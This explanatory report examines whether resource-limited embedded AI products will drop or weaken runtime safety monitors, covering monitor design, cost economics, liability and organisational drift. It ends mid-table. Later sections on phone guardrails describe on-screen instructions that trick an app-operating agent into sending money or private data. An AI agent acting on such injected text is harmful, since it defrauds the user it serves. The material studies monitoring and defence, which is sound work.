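# Whether runtime oversight will be dropped in AI products short of computing power

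## What runtime oversight is and how it can be lost

Runtime oversight means checking a system while it operates, using a mechanism called a monitor. When something goes wrong, the monitor can trigger a block, a warning or a stop. A lift whose motor cannot run while the doors are open has a very simple monitor. Monitors for artificial intelligence check functions that engineers trained rather than programmed line by line, such as a network that finds pedestrians in a camera image.

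An embedded AI product runs AI on its own built-in computer under fixed limits of processing, memory, power and cost. Cars, phones, drones, home robots and talking toys all qualify, but their computers differ enormously. *Toward a Modular Architecture for Embedded AI Agent Systems at the Edge* (2026) distinguishes boards with gigabytes of working memory, which can run small language models, from microcontrollers, the single-chip computers in cheap devices, which typically have less than 512 kilobytes. Some microcontrollers have only a few kilobytes and run on milliwatts or less, according to the survey *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (2025). On any of these machines, a monitor uses resources that could go to features customers pay for. This gives makers a reason to drop the monitor, which can mean several different things.

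### How a monitor works

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) begins with the example of a mobile robot in a factory that must not collide with a human. No sensor measures that directly, so engineers have a computer check that the robot's braking distance stays shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle a laser detects.

Suppose a delivery cart travels at 2 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is v²/2a, or 1 metre. A person steps out 1.5 metres ahead, and the AI that steers the cart from camera images fails to detect them. The cart covers the spare half metre in 250 milliseconds, so braking has to begin within that time to avoid a collision.

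The monitor's first step is to observe. On the cart, it reads the laser and the speed. Other monitors read the AI's input before the model processes it, the values inside the network's hidden layers, or the output. Some networks also output confidence scores for their answers, but these scores are often high even when the answers are wrong.

The monitor then makes a comparison, either with a limit or with a second opinion. The cart's limit is easy to write down, but limits are harder to state when the AI interprets images. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three that a monitor might use, and tests them on software that finds the runway in a landing aircraft's camera image. A monitor can check whether the aircraft is within the operating conditions its designers specified, whether the image resembles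 the training data, or whether this particular network is likely to get the image wrong. These checks often give different results. A network can handle an unfamiliar image and fail on an ordinary one, so unfamiliarity is only a rough guide to error.

A system can check a network's output against another sensor, another network, or repeated runs of the same network on slightly altered copies of the image. Repeated runs multiply the computing required, and Ferreira and colleagues doubt that many systems with tight timing and power limits can support them.

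A monitor can often be much smaller than the function it checks, because checking an answer tends to be easier than finding one. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, used this difference in difficulty in a self-driving design called certified control, in which the main controller works out the next step and a small checker verifies it. The cart's laser rule needs only a few arithmetic operations. The difference is smaller in perception, because no short formula confirms that an image contains no pedestrian. Without a laser or something like it, the checker may have to be a neural network too.

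The third step, the decision, turns the comparison into a verdict. A strict threshold stops the cart for harmless things, while a loose one misses real dangers. The verdict also has to come early. Aurandt, Jones and Rozier, in *Towards a Safe, Verified Runtime Monitor for Embedded Systems*, describe R2U2, a monitor for small computers that checks streams of data against timed rules. One type of rule requires a condition to hold until some event occurs. Earlier versions of R2U2 waited for data on both the condition and the event, even when the event alone was enough to decide. The new version gives its verdict as soon as it has enough data. While writing proofs for the new version, the team found several errors in the old code. Errors in a monitor can cause false verdicts, which can do harm of their own.

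Once a monitor detects a problem, the device has to respond. Many research monitors only raise a flag, but the most common response beyond that is to switch to a simpler controller that does not depend on the suspect component, an arrangement engineers call Simplex. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a version in which the learned controller operates only while the monitored conditions hold. Otherwise, a verified controller takes over, though it may be much less capable. The switching decision can take little computing time. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026), it took under 10% of the control period on a mobile robot.

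The last step is to reach a safe state, a condition the device can enter after a detected failure without unreasonable risk. For the cart, standing still is usually enough. A drone in flight cannot just cut its motors. A car on a motorway has no easy option either, since emergency braking may cause a crash and handing control to the driver is hazardous when the reaction has to be fast.

Runtime oversight has to detect a fault and respond to it before a deadline. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, calls this deadline the fault tolerant time interval, which is the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. Texas Instruments (2023), in the safety manual for a family of microcontrollers, divides the interval into the longest time a check needs to detect the fault and the time the system needs to react. The check must run often enough for both to fit within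 the interval. The interval is inexact because, according to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024), engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs but rely on subjective judgement for when the hazardous event begins.

### What does not count as a monitor

Testing before release, safety training and logging all make products safer, but none of them is runtime oversight. Testing ends before the customer switches the device on. For AI that interprets images, it also can't cover every scene the device may meet, which is a large part of why Ferreira and colleagues want monitors. Safety training makes the model behave badly less often, but if the training fails in some situation, no separate safeguard catches the result.

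Logging is the easiest to confuse with a monitor, because it also runs during operation and may use the same detector. Companies commonly store camera frames from devices in use, label them later and retrain the model. This helps the next version but doesn't protect the person in front of the cart today. A log becomes part of a monitor only when a person or program acts on it in time.

A maker who drops a monitor and spends the money on better testing might end up with a safer product. The product would still have less runtime oversight, so it makes sense to judge its safety and its runtime oversight separately.

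### The four budgets

A monitor uses processing time, memory and power, generates heat, and adds to the product's unit cost. These demands interact. Suppose the cart's maker finds the laser too expensive and instead checks the steering AI with a second, smaller neural network that uses the same camera images. The computer receives an image every 50 milliseconds. Steering takes 35 milliseconds and the check takes 10, which leaves 5 to spare.

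The maker now wants the cart to follow its owner, which takes another 8 milliseconds per image. That brings the total to 53 milliseconds, more than the time available for each image.

The maker could spread each check over two images. This reduces the load to 48 milliseconds, but the monitor then examines only every second image and can take 50 milliseconds longer to detect a missed person. The maker could also run the processor faster, but that drains the battery and heats the sealed case. A chip that gets too hot slows down to prevent damage, so the overrun returns in warm weather. A smaller checking network would save time and memory but may miss more people. If the three networks no longer fit in working memory together, the computer has to fetch one from slower storage for every run, which takes additional time.

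A second chip for the monitor would solve the timing problem, but it would also draw power, take up space on the circuit board and raise the cost of parts for each cart. A 4-dollar chip adds 2 million dollars to a production run of half a million carts. By contrast, the laser that the maker gave up needed almost no computing but cost a lot per cart. How easily a product can accommodate a monitor therefore depends on which resource is scarcest in that product.

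### Five outcomes

The maker may never fit a monitor, so the cart goes on sale with nothing to check the steering AI. This is the hardest loss to document because there is no earlier version to compare with. It is also a loss only if we judge that the device needed a monitor. A toy that uses AI to choose between six songs, for example, does not need one.

Removal, by contrast, means the maker takes out a monitor that existed in a prototype, an earlier model or units already sold. A software update can remove it overnight.

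A weakened monitor still runs but catches fewer problems, or catches them later. The maker may run it less often, loosen its threshold or swap in a smaller model. If the cart's check ran every 300 milliseconds, it could miss the 250-millisecond deadline for the person 1.5 metres away. The specification sheet could still list a collision monitor.

The monitor can also lose processor time to the AI it is supposed to check, even if nobody changes the monitor or its settings. The steering network and the new feature get priority on the processor, and the check runs in whatever time remains. If crowded scenes take longer to process, the check will run least often when the most people are around.

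Finally, the maker may replace the monitor with something cheaper that works as well, which keeps oversight intact. To work as well, the replacement must catch the same dangerous failures (the automotive standards measure this as diagnostic coverage), meet the same deadline and lead to the same safe state. It must also not fail together with the function it checks. Replacing the cart's laser with a second network on the same camera does not meet this last condition, because dirt on the lens can defeat the steering and the check at once.

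Telling whether oversight has been replaced or weakened requires measurement, and the measurements for AI monitors are poor. For example, some monitors save memory by recording only whether each neuron in a layer was active, not how strongly. This may work just as well, or it may make the monitor worse at detecting problems. Ferreira and colleagues found conflicting experimental results across the field and no common way of evaluating monitors. A maker could therefore sincerely but wrongly believe that a monitor that needs fewer resources is just as good.

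### Borderline cases

A watchdog timer is the most common monitor in small computers. A counter runs down towards zero, and the software has to reset it at regular intervals. If the software hangs, the counter reaches zero and the computer restarts. The watchdog fits the definition because it observes, compares and acts. But it checks only that the software keeps resetting the counter, so a pedestrian detector that wrongly reports a clear path every 50 milliseconds will never set it off. And a restart is a safe state only if the device is harmless while it restarts.

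Watchdog timers illustrate most of the ways runtime oversight can be lost. Koopman (2010), an embedded-software specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, writes in the blog post *top two mistakes with watchdog timers* that the most common mistake is not using one. The second is having a hardware timer restart the watchdog's countdown. If the watchdog trips after 250 milliseconds and the timer restarts it every 200, the main program can hang without tripping it. Koopman considers this in some ways worse than switching the watchdog off, because people believe it is working. A long timeout has a similar effect. Koopman (2014), in *proper watchdog timer use*, calculates that if a task must run every 5 milliseconds, an 800-millisecond limit gives no sign of trouble until the task is 795 milliseconds late. Programmers also suspend the watchdog during long jobs such as downloading new firmware.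 They usually justify this by saying they know the job runs fine, but EmbeddedRelated's *Watchdog Timer Anti-patterns* argues that they presumably know this of every task they ship, so the same reasoning would justify removing the watchdog altogether.

Replacing a separate watchdog chip with a cheaper one built into the processor is sensible in a kitchen radio but weakens oversight in a machine that can injure someone. *Comparison of Internal and External Watchdog Timers* (2008), from the chip maker Analog Devices, puts the cost of a built-in watchdog at essentially zero, but software, including software that has gone wrong, can disable almost all of them. A separate chip costs more, but it has its own clock, and runaway code can't disable it if the designers connect it properly.

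Running a check on a remote server moves most of the computing out of the product. The check is a monitor if the device waits for the answer and receives it before the deadline, but only a log if the server just stores what it receives. A device that carries on unchecked whenever the connection drops is a doubtful case, because it has oversight only while it is connected. *Edge AI and TinyML for Resource-Constrained Agriculture* (2026) notes that the smallest devices may have no continuous network access at all. A remote check is also unusually easy to remove, because the maker can end monitoring on every unit already sold by switching off the server.

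Whether a driver-facing camera oversees AI depends on who is driving. While a person drives unaided, the camera monitors a human being, and losing it would not be a loss of oversight over AI. Once the car steers itself and relies on the driver to take over, the camera checks whether the driver is available to bring the car to a safe state. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) on distraction warnings require the system to follow where the driver is looking. At 50 km/h or more, it must warn a driver whose gaze has stayed on a defined low area, roughly the lap and the lower dashboard, for 3.5 seconds. From 20 km/h up to that speed, the limit is 6 seconds. The system must also test itself before it starts work and show a constant signal if it has failed permanently. A UN regulation based on these rules followed in March 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs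 (2026). In the terms used above, the EU rules permit replacement but not removal, because the distraction system may switch off automatically while an assistance system is steering and controlling speed only if that assistance system contains an appropriate driver monitor of its own.

The same rules let the driver switch the warning off by hand. The driver, not the maker, then removes the oversight for the rest of that trip. The system must return to normal operation each time someone starts the vehicle. If the system instead remembered the driver's choice, switching the warning off once could silence it for years, and the maker would have decided to allow that.

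## The argument that scarcity removes oversight

A maker who runs short of computing power, battery life or money has to cut something. A simple argument suggests that the monitor will tend to go first. It has four premises:

1. The monitor uses a resource that the product is short of.
2. Customers see no benefit from the monitor while nothing goes wrong.
3. When something does go wrong, the maker pays for only part of the harm.
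4. Nothing binding, such as a law or a contract, makes it costly to leave the monitor out.

A maker that cuts a feature loses sales at once. If the four premises hold, cutting the monitor causes no visible loss this year and little later, so the maker cuts the monitor first when the budget tightens. Whether the premises hold depends on the product. All four may hold for a cheap talking toy, while one or two may fail for a car.

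### The break-even condition

A maker who cares only about money will fit a monitor if it costs less than it saves the maker. For each unit sold, that means:

c < p × d × L × s

Here c is the cost of the monitor, p is the chance that the unit has a dangerous failure during its life, and d is the share of those failures that the monitor catches. L is the harm from one failure, in money, and s is the share of that harm the maker bears.

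Suppose, with invented numbers, that each delivery cart has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a dangerous failure, a failure does $10 million of harm, and the monitor catches 90% of failures. The monitor then prevents $90 of expected harm per cart. A maker that bears all the harm would pay $20 for the monitor, but a maker that bears a tenth of it would save only $9 and would drop the monitor. At that price, the maker loses money on the monitor if its share of the harm is below about 22%.

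Over a production run of half a million carts, the maker who drops the monitor saves $10 million. Four or five more accidents happen, causing about $45 million of harm, of which the maker pays $4.5 million. Any monitor that costs between $9 and $90 a cart prevents more harm than it costs, but the maker still saves money by leaving it out. If the monitor costs more than $90, even a maker who pays for all the harm would leave it out, and might prevent more harm by spending the money elsewhere.

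Scarcity can raise c, the cost of the monitor. If the monitor takes processor time that a new feature needs, c includes the profit the feature would have earned as well as the cost of parts. Suppose a feature that makes the cart follow its owner would add $75 of profit per cart, and the computer has room for either the feature or the monitor, but not both. The monitor now costs $95 instead of $20, and even the maker who bears all the harm drops it. That maker would have kept the same monitor, against the same danger, on a computer with time to spare.

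False alarms are a further cost. Each one stops the cart for no reason, and the maker pays through support calls, returns and bad reviews. If a cart has n false alarms during its life and each costs the maker a dollars, the condition becomes:

c + n × a < p × d × L × s

With 20 false alarms at $2 each, the $20 monitor costs $60 in total, which is still worth paying for a maker who bears all the harm. With 50 false alarms it costs $120, more than the $90 it saves. That maker might then loosen the threshold, so that the monitor catches 60% of failures instead of 90% but raises only 5 false alarms. The benefit falls to $60 and the cost to $30, so the maker keeps the weakened monitor. A maker who bears a tenth of the harm saves only $6 with the looser monitor, so it drops that one too.

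In practice the comparison is less even than this. The maker can count false alarms within weeks of launch, but dangerous failures are so rare that it may have to guess p from a handful of accidents, or from none.

The best reply to the claim that a monitor only takes resources away is that some monitors are worth more to the maker than the resources they use. A check that stops the cart before it hits a shelf saves on repairs, and in one test of an AI agent on a phone, a guardrail model (a separate model that judges the agent's proposed actions) raised the share of tasks completed. No one needs to force a maker to keep a monitor like that. But the maker will probably tune it for the failures that annoy customers every day, which may have little in common with the rare ones that injure people. The part of the monitor that catches only rare dangers still earns nothing, so the maker has little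 commercial reason to keep it if memory runs short.

### Safety that buyers cannot inspect

Well-informed buyers would solve much of the problem. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, give the example of a $25 chainsaw guard that reduces accident losses by $100. Buyers who understand this will pay $25 more for the saw, so the maker fits the guard.

*Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2010) sets out the general version. Buyers reduce the price they are willing to pay by the harm they expect the product to cause them. The maker therefore faces the full cost of an accident whether or not the law makes it pay, because it must either compensate the victim or charge less. It does best by choosing the level of care that minimises combined production and accident costs. In this idealised market, that holds for a monopolist as well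 as a firm with many competitors.

The result depends on buyers being able to see how much care the maker takes. If they can't, the price depends on their guess, so extra care raises the maker's costs but not the price. A maker who faces no liability then takes as little care as possible, and buyers who understand this pay only for that minimum. A maker can't sell a safer cart at a fair price, because buyers have no reason to believe it is safer. Daughety and Reinganum describe this as a version of George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who can't tell good used cars from bad will pay only for average quality, so owners of good cars may stop selling.

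Owners find it especially hard to verify that a monitor works. Most hidden qualities become apparent with use, as when a battery wears out early, but someone who has owned a cart for ten years without an accident still doesn't know whether it had a working monitor.

Makers could try to prove that their monitors work. If proof were free and believable, the maker with the best monitor would publish its results so it could charge more, then the second best would, and so on, until buyers assumed that a maker who published nothing had a bad monitor. When proof is expensive, Daughety and Reinganum note, only the makers of safer products find it worthwhile. Believable proof is even harder for AI monitors because there is no common way to evaluate them.

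Buyers do notice accidents, though, and a maker's sales can fall sharply as a result. Polinsky and Shavell report that the painkiller Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% after seven people died from contaminated capsules in 1982. Odwalla's juice sales fell by 90% in 1996 after contaminated products killed one person and sickened sixty others. Audi's US sales fell by 69% after reports of sudden acceleration, even though the cars may have had no mechanical fault. Safety can also attract customers. Volvo charges more for its cars partly because of their crash-test results, and Cirrus became the best-selling maker of four-seat, single-engine aircraft in significant part by fitting parachutes that lower the whole plane to the ground.

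In the break-even condition, a reputational loss adds to s and can push it above 1. If one publicised accident costs the cart's maker $30 million in lost profits, three times the harm itself, the monitor is worth $270 per cart for that reason alone. The objection is therefore serious for famous brands. But if the public connects only one accident in twenty with the steering AI, the expected loss is $1.5 million per accident, and the monitor is worth $13.50, less than it costs.

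Polinsky and Shavell themselves expect weak market pressure when harms are small, rare, delayed, concealed or hard to trace to the product. They also expect less pressure on products that sell in small numbers, because the media and regulators pay less attention to them. A little-known brand of home robot, for example, may get less attention than a popular car. The visible safety features that sell well, such as a parachute, are also ones that buyers can understand at a glance.

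### Who pays for the harm

The cart may hit someone who never bought one. Polinsky and Shavell accept that market forces do not penalise a firm for injuring strangers, so they think the case for liability is stronger there. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which is about general-purpose AI rather than small devices, companies also have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

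The maker's share of the harm depends heavily on liability law, but also on its assets. A company with $2 million in assets cannot pay for $10 million of harm, whatever a court decides, so lawyers would call it judgment-proof. It bears at most 20% of the harm, which makes the monitor worth at most $18 to it. It will therefore drop the $20 monitor even if the law holds it fully responsible.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that firms which invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to faster competitors. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that competition has more mixed effects, using a mathematical model of one company that supplies a language model and several competing firms that use it. In the model, accidents cost these firms money, so a firm that prevents them has lower costs and an advantage over its rivals. Competition generally leads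 the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The supplier, however, may invest too little, because its fees do not fully reflect the benefit to everyone else.

Tsoy's result is a good reason not to blame competition as such. But the model covers lower-impact errors, not catastrophes, and its firms bear the cost of accidents, while the argument about monitors depends on firms not bearing it. The model also lets firms improve safety by collecting more data, without making the AI less useful, whereas a monitor on a full processor displaces something useful. Competition probably strengthens whichever incentive the maker already has, whether that is to prevent accidents because they are expensive for it or to save $20 a cart because they are cheap.

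*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurance makes a maker take account of harm that it would otherwise ignore. (Trout works for a company that insures AI.) Buying insurance at first gives the maker less reason to prevent accidents, because the insurer pays for them. Insurers can counter this by leaving part of each loss with the maker, inspecting the product, charging riskier makers more, or refusing to insure a product without certain safeguards.

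But an insurer only cares about the claims it expects to pay. If the law makes the cart's maker pay a tenth of the harm, the monitor saves the insurer $9 per cart, so the insurer can't afford to offer a discount that covers a $20 monitor. Insurance helps more with the company that is fully liable but has only $2 million. If the law required that company to carry $10 million of cover, the insurer would have up to $90 per cart at stake and good reason to insist on the monitor.

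That would be a legal requirement rather than a product of the market, and the insurer would still need to know whether the monitor worked. Trout also acknowledges cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged superficial compliance. Trout considers insurance most promising for catastrophic accidents that harm people other than customers, and much less promising for product accidents and small risks. That makes it a weak safeguard for most toys, phones and home robots.

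### Losing a monitor without deciding to

Organisations often lose their safeguards without anyone deciding that the benefits of doing so outweigh the drawbacks. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, the safety researcher Rasmussen (1997) describes people at work as moving within a space that has three boundaries. Beyond the first, the company fails financially; beyond the second, the workload is unacceptable; and beyond the third, performance is unacceptable and an accident may follow. Managers push for lower costs, which moves work away from the first boundary, and staff look for easier ways to work, which moves it away from the second. Both pressures move work towards the third. People constantly try small variations in how they work, and under these pressures the variations add up to a steady drift towards an accident.

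Rasmussen explains that backup safeguards make it harder to notice when someone weakens a defence, because weakening one of several defences against the same accident has no visible effect. Whether it is safe to weaken one depends on what other people, often in a different department, have done to the rest.

The cart shows how this could happen. The software team, short of processor time, lets the check take up to 200 milliseconds, still within the 250 available when a person steps out 1.5 metres ahead. Later, another team raises the top speed by 10%, to 2.2 metres per second. The stopping distance grows from 1 metre to 1.21, and the time left to start braking falls to about 130 milliseconds. Both teams acted reasonably given what they knew, but the monitor is now too slow, and the carts will work normally until someone steps out.

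Rasmussen drew on investigations of disasters such as Bhopal, Chernobyl and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, where people in separate parts of the shipping company had each tried to save money without seeing the whole system. These cases cover only organisations that drifted too far, so they show little about how many others stopped in time. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift in a computer simulation, so the explanation is at least consistent, but the simulation doesn't show how common drift is among companies that make consumer products.

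Rasmussen is sceptical of simply adding a larger safety margin, because people tend to adapt and use it up. Safety campaigns counter the drift, but only while they continue. Rasmussen prefers to make the boundary visible to the people near it. The cart's maker could do this by showing both teams how many milliseconds remain between the slowest check and the braking deadline.

In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, the sociologist Vaughan explains how people come to accept warning signs that they can see, which she calls the normalization of deviance. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 after a seal in one of its booster rockets failed. Engineers had found damage to the boosters after earlier flights. Each time, they analysed the increased risk and concluded that it was acceptable. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became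 a Case Study* recounts that they also added heat-resistant putty, and that the repairs seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning safely.

Vaughan gives three reasons for it. The engineers who worked on the boosters developed a shared belief that the risk was acceptable. NASA's concern with cost and schedule made it hard to halt flights long enough for more tests. And the size and structure of the organisation kept outsiders from seeing the pattern, since senior managers depended on what the engineers told them.

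The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), which investigated the loss of a second shuttle, found that the same thing had happened with foam that broke off the shuttle's fuel tank. After a large piece caused damage in October 2002, managers gave the problem a lower classification than earlier foam losses and postponed the deadline for fixing it until after Columbia's final flight. The Board also found that management had gradually undone changes made after Challenger, and that staff cuts had reduced NASA's oversight of its contractors just as it came to depend on them more. Budget pressure did weaken oversight here, though it was oversight by people, not by a device. Vaughan worked on this part of the Board's report, so it is not fully independent support for the theory.

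A monitor's false alarms could easily lead to the same kind of thinking. The cart stops for a plastic bag, an engineer checks the recording, and the team decides the threshold is a little too strict. After a hundred such stops, the team has a hundred pieces of evidence for loosening it and perhaps none for keeping it. Before Challenger's launch, engineers who wanted to wait for warmer weather faced a similar problem because they could not present the numbers that NASA expected. Investigators later found a clear connection when they charted temperature against damage across all the launches, which nobody had done beforehand although the data existed.

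Vaughan's account also limits what the break-even condition can explain. Vaughan rejects the common view of managers as "amoral calculators" who break rules whenever they would gain from it, and cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies that found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two. Private companies may calculate more, but the condition is still best understood as describing which way the incentives push, not what people discuss in meetings. A maker may lose a monitor that was worth keeping even by its own figures, and the threat of a larger fine may not prevent this if nobody does the calculation.

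Professional norms may not be enough to protect runtime oversight. Engineers take safety seriously and could refuse to ship a product without a monitor, but Vaughan points out that they learn to treat trade-offs between cost and safety as routine, and to accept a design that is good enough. Fitting a smaller checking network to save memory is ordinary engineering, and few would see it as a breach of professional duty.

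Norms are more promising when written down as rules. Vaughan finds that people in organisations follow rules more than they weigh costs and benefits, and that the booster team followed NASA's rules unfailingly. A written requirement to keep the monitor might therefore survive pressures that good intentions would not. But the decision to launch Challenger broke no rules, so the requirement would also have to cover the right things, including how fast the monitor must react and how much it must catch.

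## What monitors cost in computing, memory, power and money

The argument's first premise is that a monitor uses a resource the product is short of. How far that is true depends mostly on what the monitor checks. A rule-based monitor for a satellite's power supply runs on a microcontroller with 48 kilobytes of working memory, but a guardrail model that reads a phone's screen needs about 80,000 times as much memory and takes nearly five seconds per decision.

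### Rules and physical limits

The monitors that use the fewest resources check written rules. R2U2, the monitor for small computers, turns sensor readings into true-or-false statements, such as "the battery voltage is low". Its rules combine these statements over time, for example "if the voltage is low, the radio must be off within ten seconds". R2U2 breaks each rule into small steps, and each step keeps a short queue of recent verdicts. While a verdict stays the same, R2U2 saves memory by updating one entry instead of adding new ones.

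Aurandt and colleagues ran several sets of rules on a 48 MHz microcontroller. Sixteen rules for a sounding rocket's braking system took 2.5 milliseconds on average, and 22 rules for a small satellite's power system took 5.4 milliseconds. The slowest set, 35 randomly written rules about past events, took 8.0 milliseconds. The delivery cart's camera produces an image every 50 milliseconds, so the satellite's rules would use about a tenth of that time even on this very slow chip.

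Better software reduced the computing that the R2U2 monitor needs without weakening it. The previous version needed eight instructions to express that exactly one of two statements is true, and the new one needs two. Changes like this made the monitor 1.5 to 10.5 times faster on a PC processor, depending on the rules it checks. A maker short of processor time may therefore be able to improve the monitor's software instead of checking less.

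But a rule can refer only to things that some signal reports, so R2U2 could not find a person in a camera image.

Checking a planned movement takes more arithmetic, but still little time. For *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, Moller, Neher and colleagues (2025) built a supervisor for the software that plans a self-driving car's path. The planner runs on a powerful computer and sends each path to a separate 800 MHz real-time processor, where the supervisor checks that the path stays within the car's limits on acceleration and turning. The supervisor also gives a negative verdict if no new path arrives in time.

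In the main comparison, each check took 1.1 milliseconds on average and 1.2 at most, well under the 100 milliseconds that the paper cites as the maximum response time for autonomous vehicles. A much faster computer averaged 0.17 milliseconds, but its slowest check took 1.5. A monitor with a deadline must be judged by its slowest check, so the cheaper, steadier processor was the better choice.

However, Moller and colleagues left out a full collision check because the small processor lacked the computing power. They plan to add a simpler one that compares boxes around the car and nearby objects at set moments. The 1.1 milliseconds therefore covers checking whether the car can drive the path, but not whether the path is free of pedestrians. This was a research prototype, so no customers were affected, but it shows that limited computing power can reduce what a monitor checks before the monitor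 is even finished.

Monitors that look ahead are harder to run on slower hardware. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes a monitor that checks whether a safety proof still holds everywhere the system could be in the near future. This takes far less computation than checking every possible situation in advance. If six variables describe the system and a check divides each into ten steps, there are a million combinations, but the system passes through only a few of them.

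For its guarantee to hold, the monitor must finish each check before the next observation. It must also look ahead for as long as the system needs to reach safety, plus two observation intervals. The cart takes one second to stop, so the monitor has to look 1.1 seconds ahead if it observes every 50 milliseconds, and 1.6 seconds ahead if it observes every 300 milliseconds. The cart could reach many more places in 1.6 seconds, and the monitor has to confirm that all of them are safe, so slower hardware would probably cause more needless stops.

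Engineers can sometimes redesign a strict check to fit in limited memory. New collision-avoidance systems for aircraft look up their advice in huge tables. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that even a heavily reduced version of the table for horizontal maneuvers exceeds 2 gigabytes, while the latest versions of one flight computer have 512 megabytes of memory. A neural network can compress the table but gets some entries wrong. Christensen and colleagues therefore compare the network with the whole table beforehand and store its errors in a small second table, which the computer checks first.

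In their best designs, the network is right for at least 97% of the entries, and the second table corrects the rest. Together they take up almost a thousand times less space for a simplified horizontal system. The full tables are up to 10,000 times larger than the simplified ones, so the method needs further development. It also requires a complete list of correct answers, which nobody has for camera images of a street. But European aviation guidelines demand correct behaviour across the whole operating range, and the engineers working under them looked for a smaller check instead of dropping it.

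### Small classifiers and probes

Monitors for language usually need a trained model, because no short formula can identify a request for help with self-harm. The standard choice is a guardrail model with 1 to 9 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a network). These models take seconds to return a result on an ordinary processor without a graphics chip.

In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) trained much smaller models to imitate Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter guardrail. One of them classifies a request in about 24 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. The small models matched Llama Guard 3 within the margin of error on text designed to be difficult, but did worse on a cleaner set of examples.

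Another of the small models wrongly flagged 3.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 4.8% for Llama Guard 3. Many of those prompts were chosen because they look harmful, so the false-alarm rate should be lower in everyday use.

These classifiers cover seven kinds of harmful request. They do not detect attempts to trick the AI into ignoring its instructions, or whether an agent is about to pay the wrong person. They would suit a talking toy better, but may not fit in its memory. A model a hundredth the size of Llama Guard 3 still has 80 million parameters, which take up 80 megabytes at one byte each. A microcontroller with 512 kilobytes of memory has less than a hundredth of that.

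If the product already runs a large network, a probe can need even less computing. Each layer of the network produces a list of numbers, called activations. A probe multiplies them by learned weights, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Engineers find the weights using activations recorded from examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe.

In a language model with 2 billion parameters and 2,048 activations per layer, a probe on one layer has about 2,000 weights, which fit in 4 kilobytes. For each word fragment, the probe adds about 2,000 multiplications to the roughly 2 billion the model already performs, an increase of about one millionth. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) mentions earlier work that classified text for safety in much this way, using the internal values of slimmed-down language models.

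Judged only by the resources they use, probes come close to refuting the first premise. But a probe relies on the activations of the network it checks, so if a steering network's activations contain no information about a pedestrian, the probe can't detect the pedestrian either. The maker also has to retrain the probe after updating the main model, and can't use a probe at all if it licenses a model whose internal values it can't read.

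### A guardrail on a phone

A full guardrail model uses much more computing power, though some of that depends on its design. In *REALGUARD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared their guardrail with GuardReasoner, which writes out about 270 word fragments of reasoning before each verdict. The 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner took 792 milliseconds per input. REALGUARD took 57 milliseconds at the same size and was slightly more accurate. It keeps its intermediate steps as numbers inside the network and writes an explanation only on request.

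Those tests ran eight inputs at a time, so they don't show how fast either model would run on a phone. But they suggest that most of the delay was avoidable. Memory use is harder to reduce, because 8 billion parameters take up 4 gigabytes even at 4 bits each.

*MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) measured a complete guardrail on phone hardware in November 2026. The guardrail monitors an AI agent that operates apps by tapping and typing for the user. An advertisement or message on the screen can contain instructions that trick such an agent into sending money or private information. MobileGrail checks each action before the phone carries it out, without needing to send the screen's contents off the device.

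The guardrail receives the user's request, the current screen, the proposed action and up to three earlier screens. It also keeps a short written record of what the user has authorised, what conflicts with that, and what the agent has already done. In one example, the agent reads the correct recipient's number in a WhatsApp message at step 2, selects the wrong recipient at step 6 and confirms the transfer at step 9. By then the message is no longer among the three earlier screens, but the record still contains the number.

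MobileGrail judges separately whether each action is unsafe and whether to block it. It labels an action unsafe only if the action itself would do the harm, such as confirming a transfer. But it may block earlier, starting from the first action that can't be explained by the user's request. It can therefore stop the agent from choosing a recipient at step 6 without learning that choosing a recipient is dangerous in general.

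Zhang and colleagues trained the monitor in two stages. They first had a larger cloud model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, work through about 21,600 steps in 32 apps, some of them imitations of real ones, and trained small models to reproduce its answers. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the small models for blocking a harmful action in time and penalise them for blocking too early or letting the action through.

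The test, MobileVeto, contains 210 unsafe sequences of actions. Each is paired with a harmless sequence in which the user authorised the same operations, so a guardrail can't score well by blocking every payment. For the phone, Zhang and colleagues used models without the reinforcement learning stage and compressed their parameters to 4 bits each, so the version that ran there is not the one that caught the most harmful actions.

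| Guardrail | Version | Harmful actions caught | Harmless tasks blocked at least once | Median time per action | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Cloud | 95.5% | 7.6% | 5.11 s | On the server |
| MobileGrail, 2B | Full precision, with reinforcement learning | 76.2% | 15.7% | Not run on the phone | Not run on the phone |
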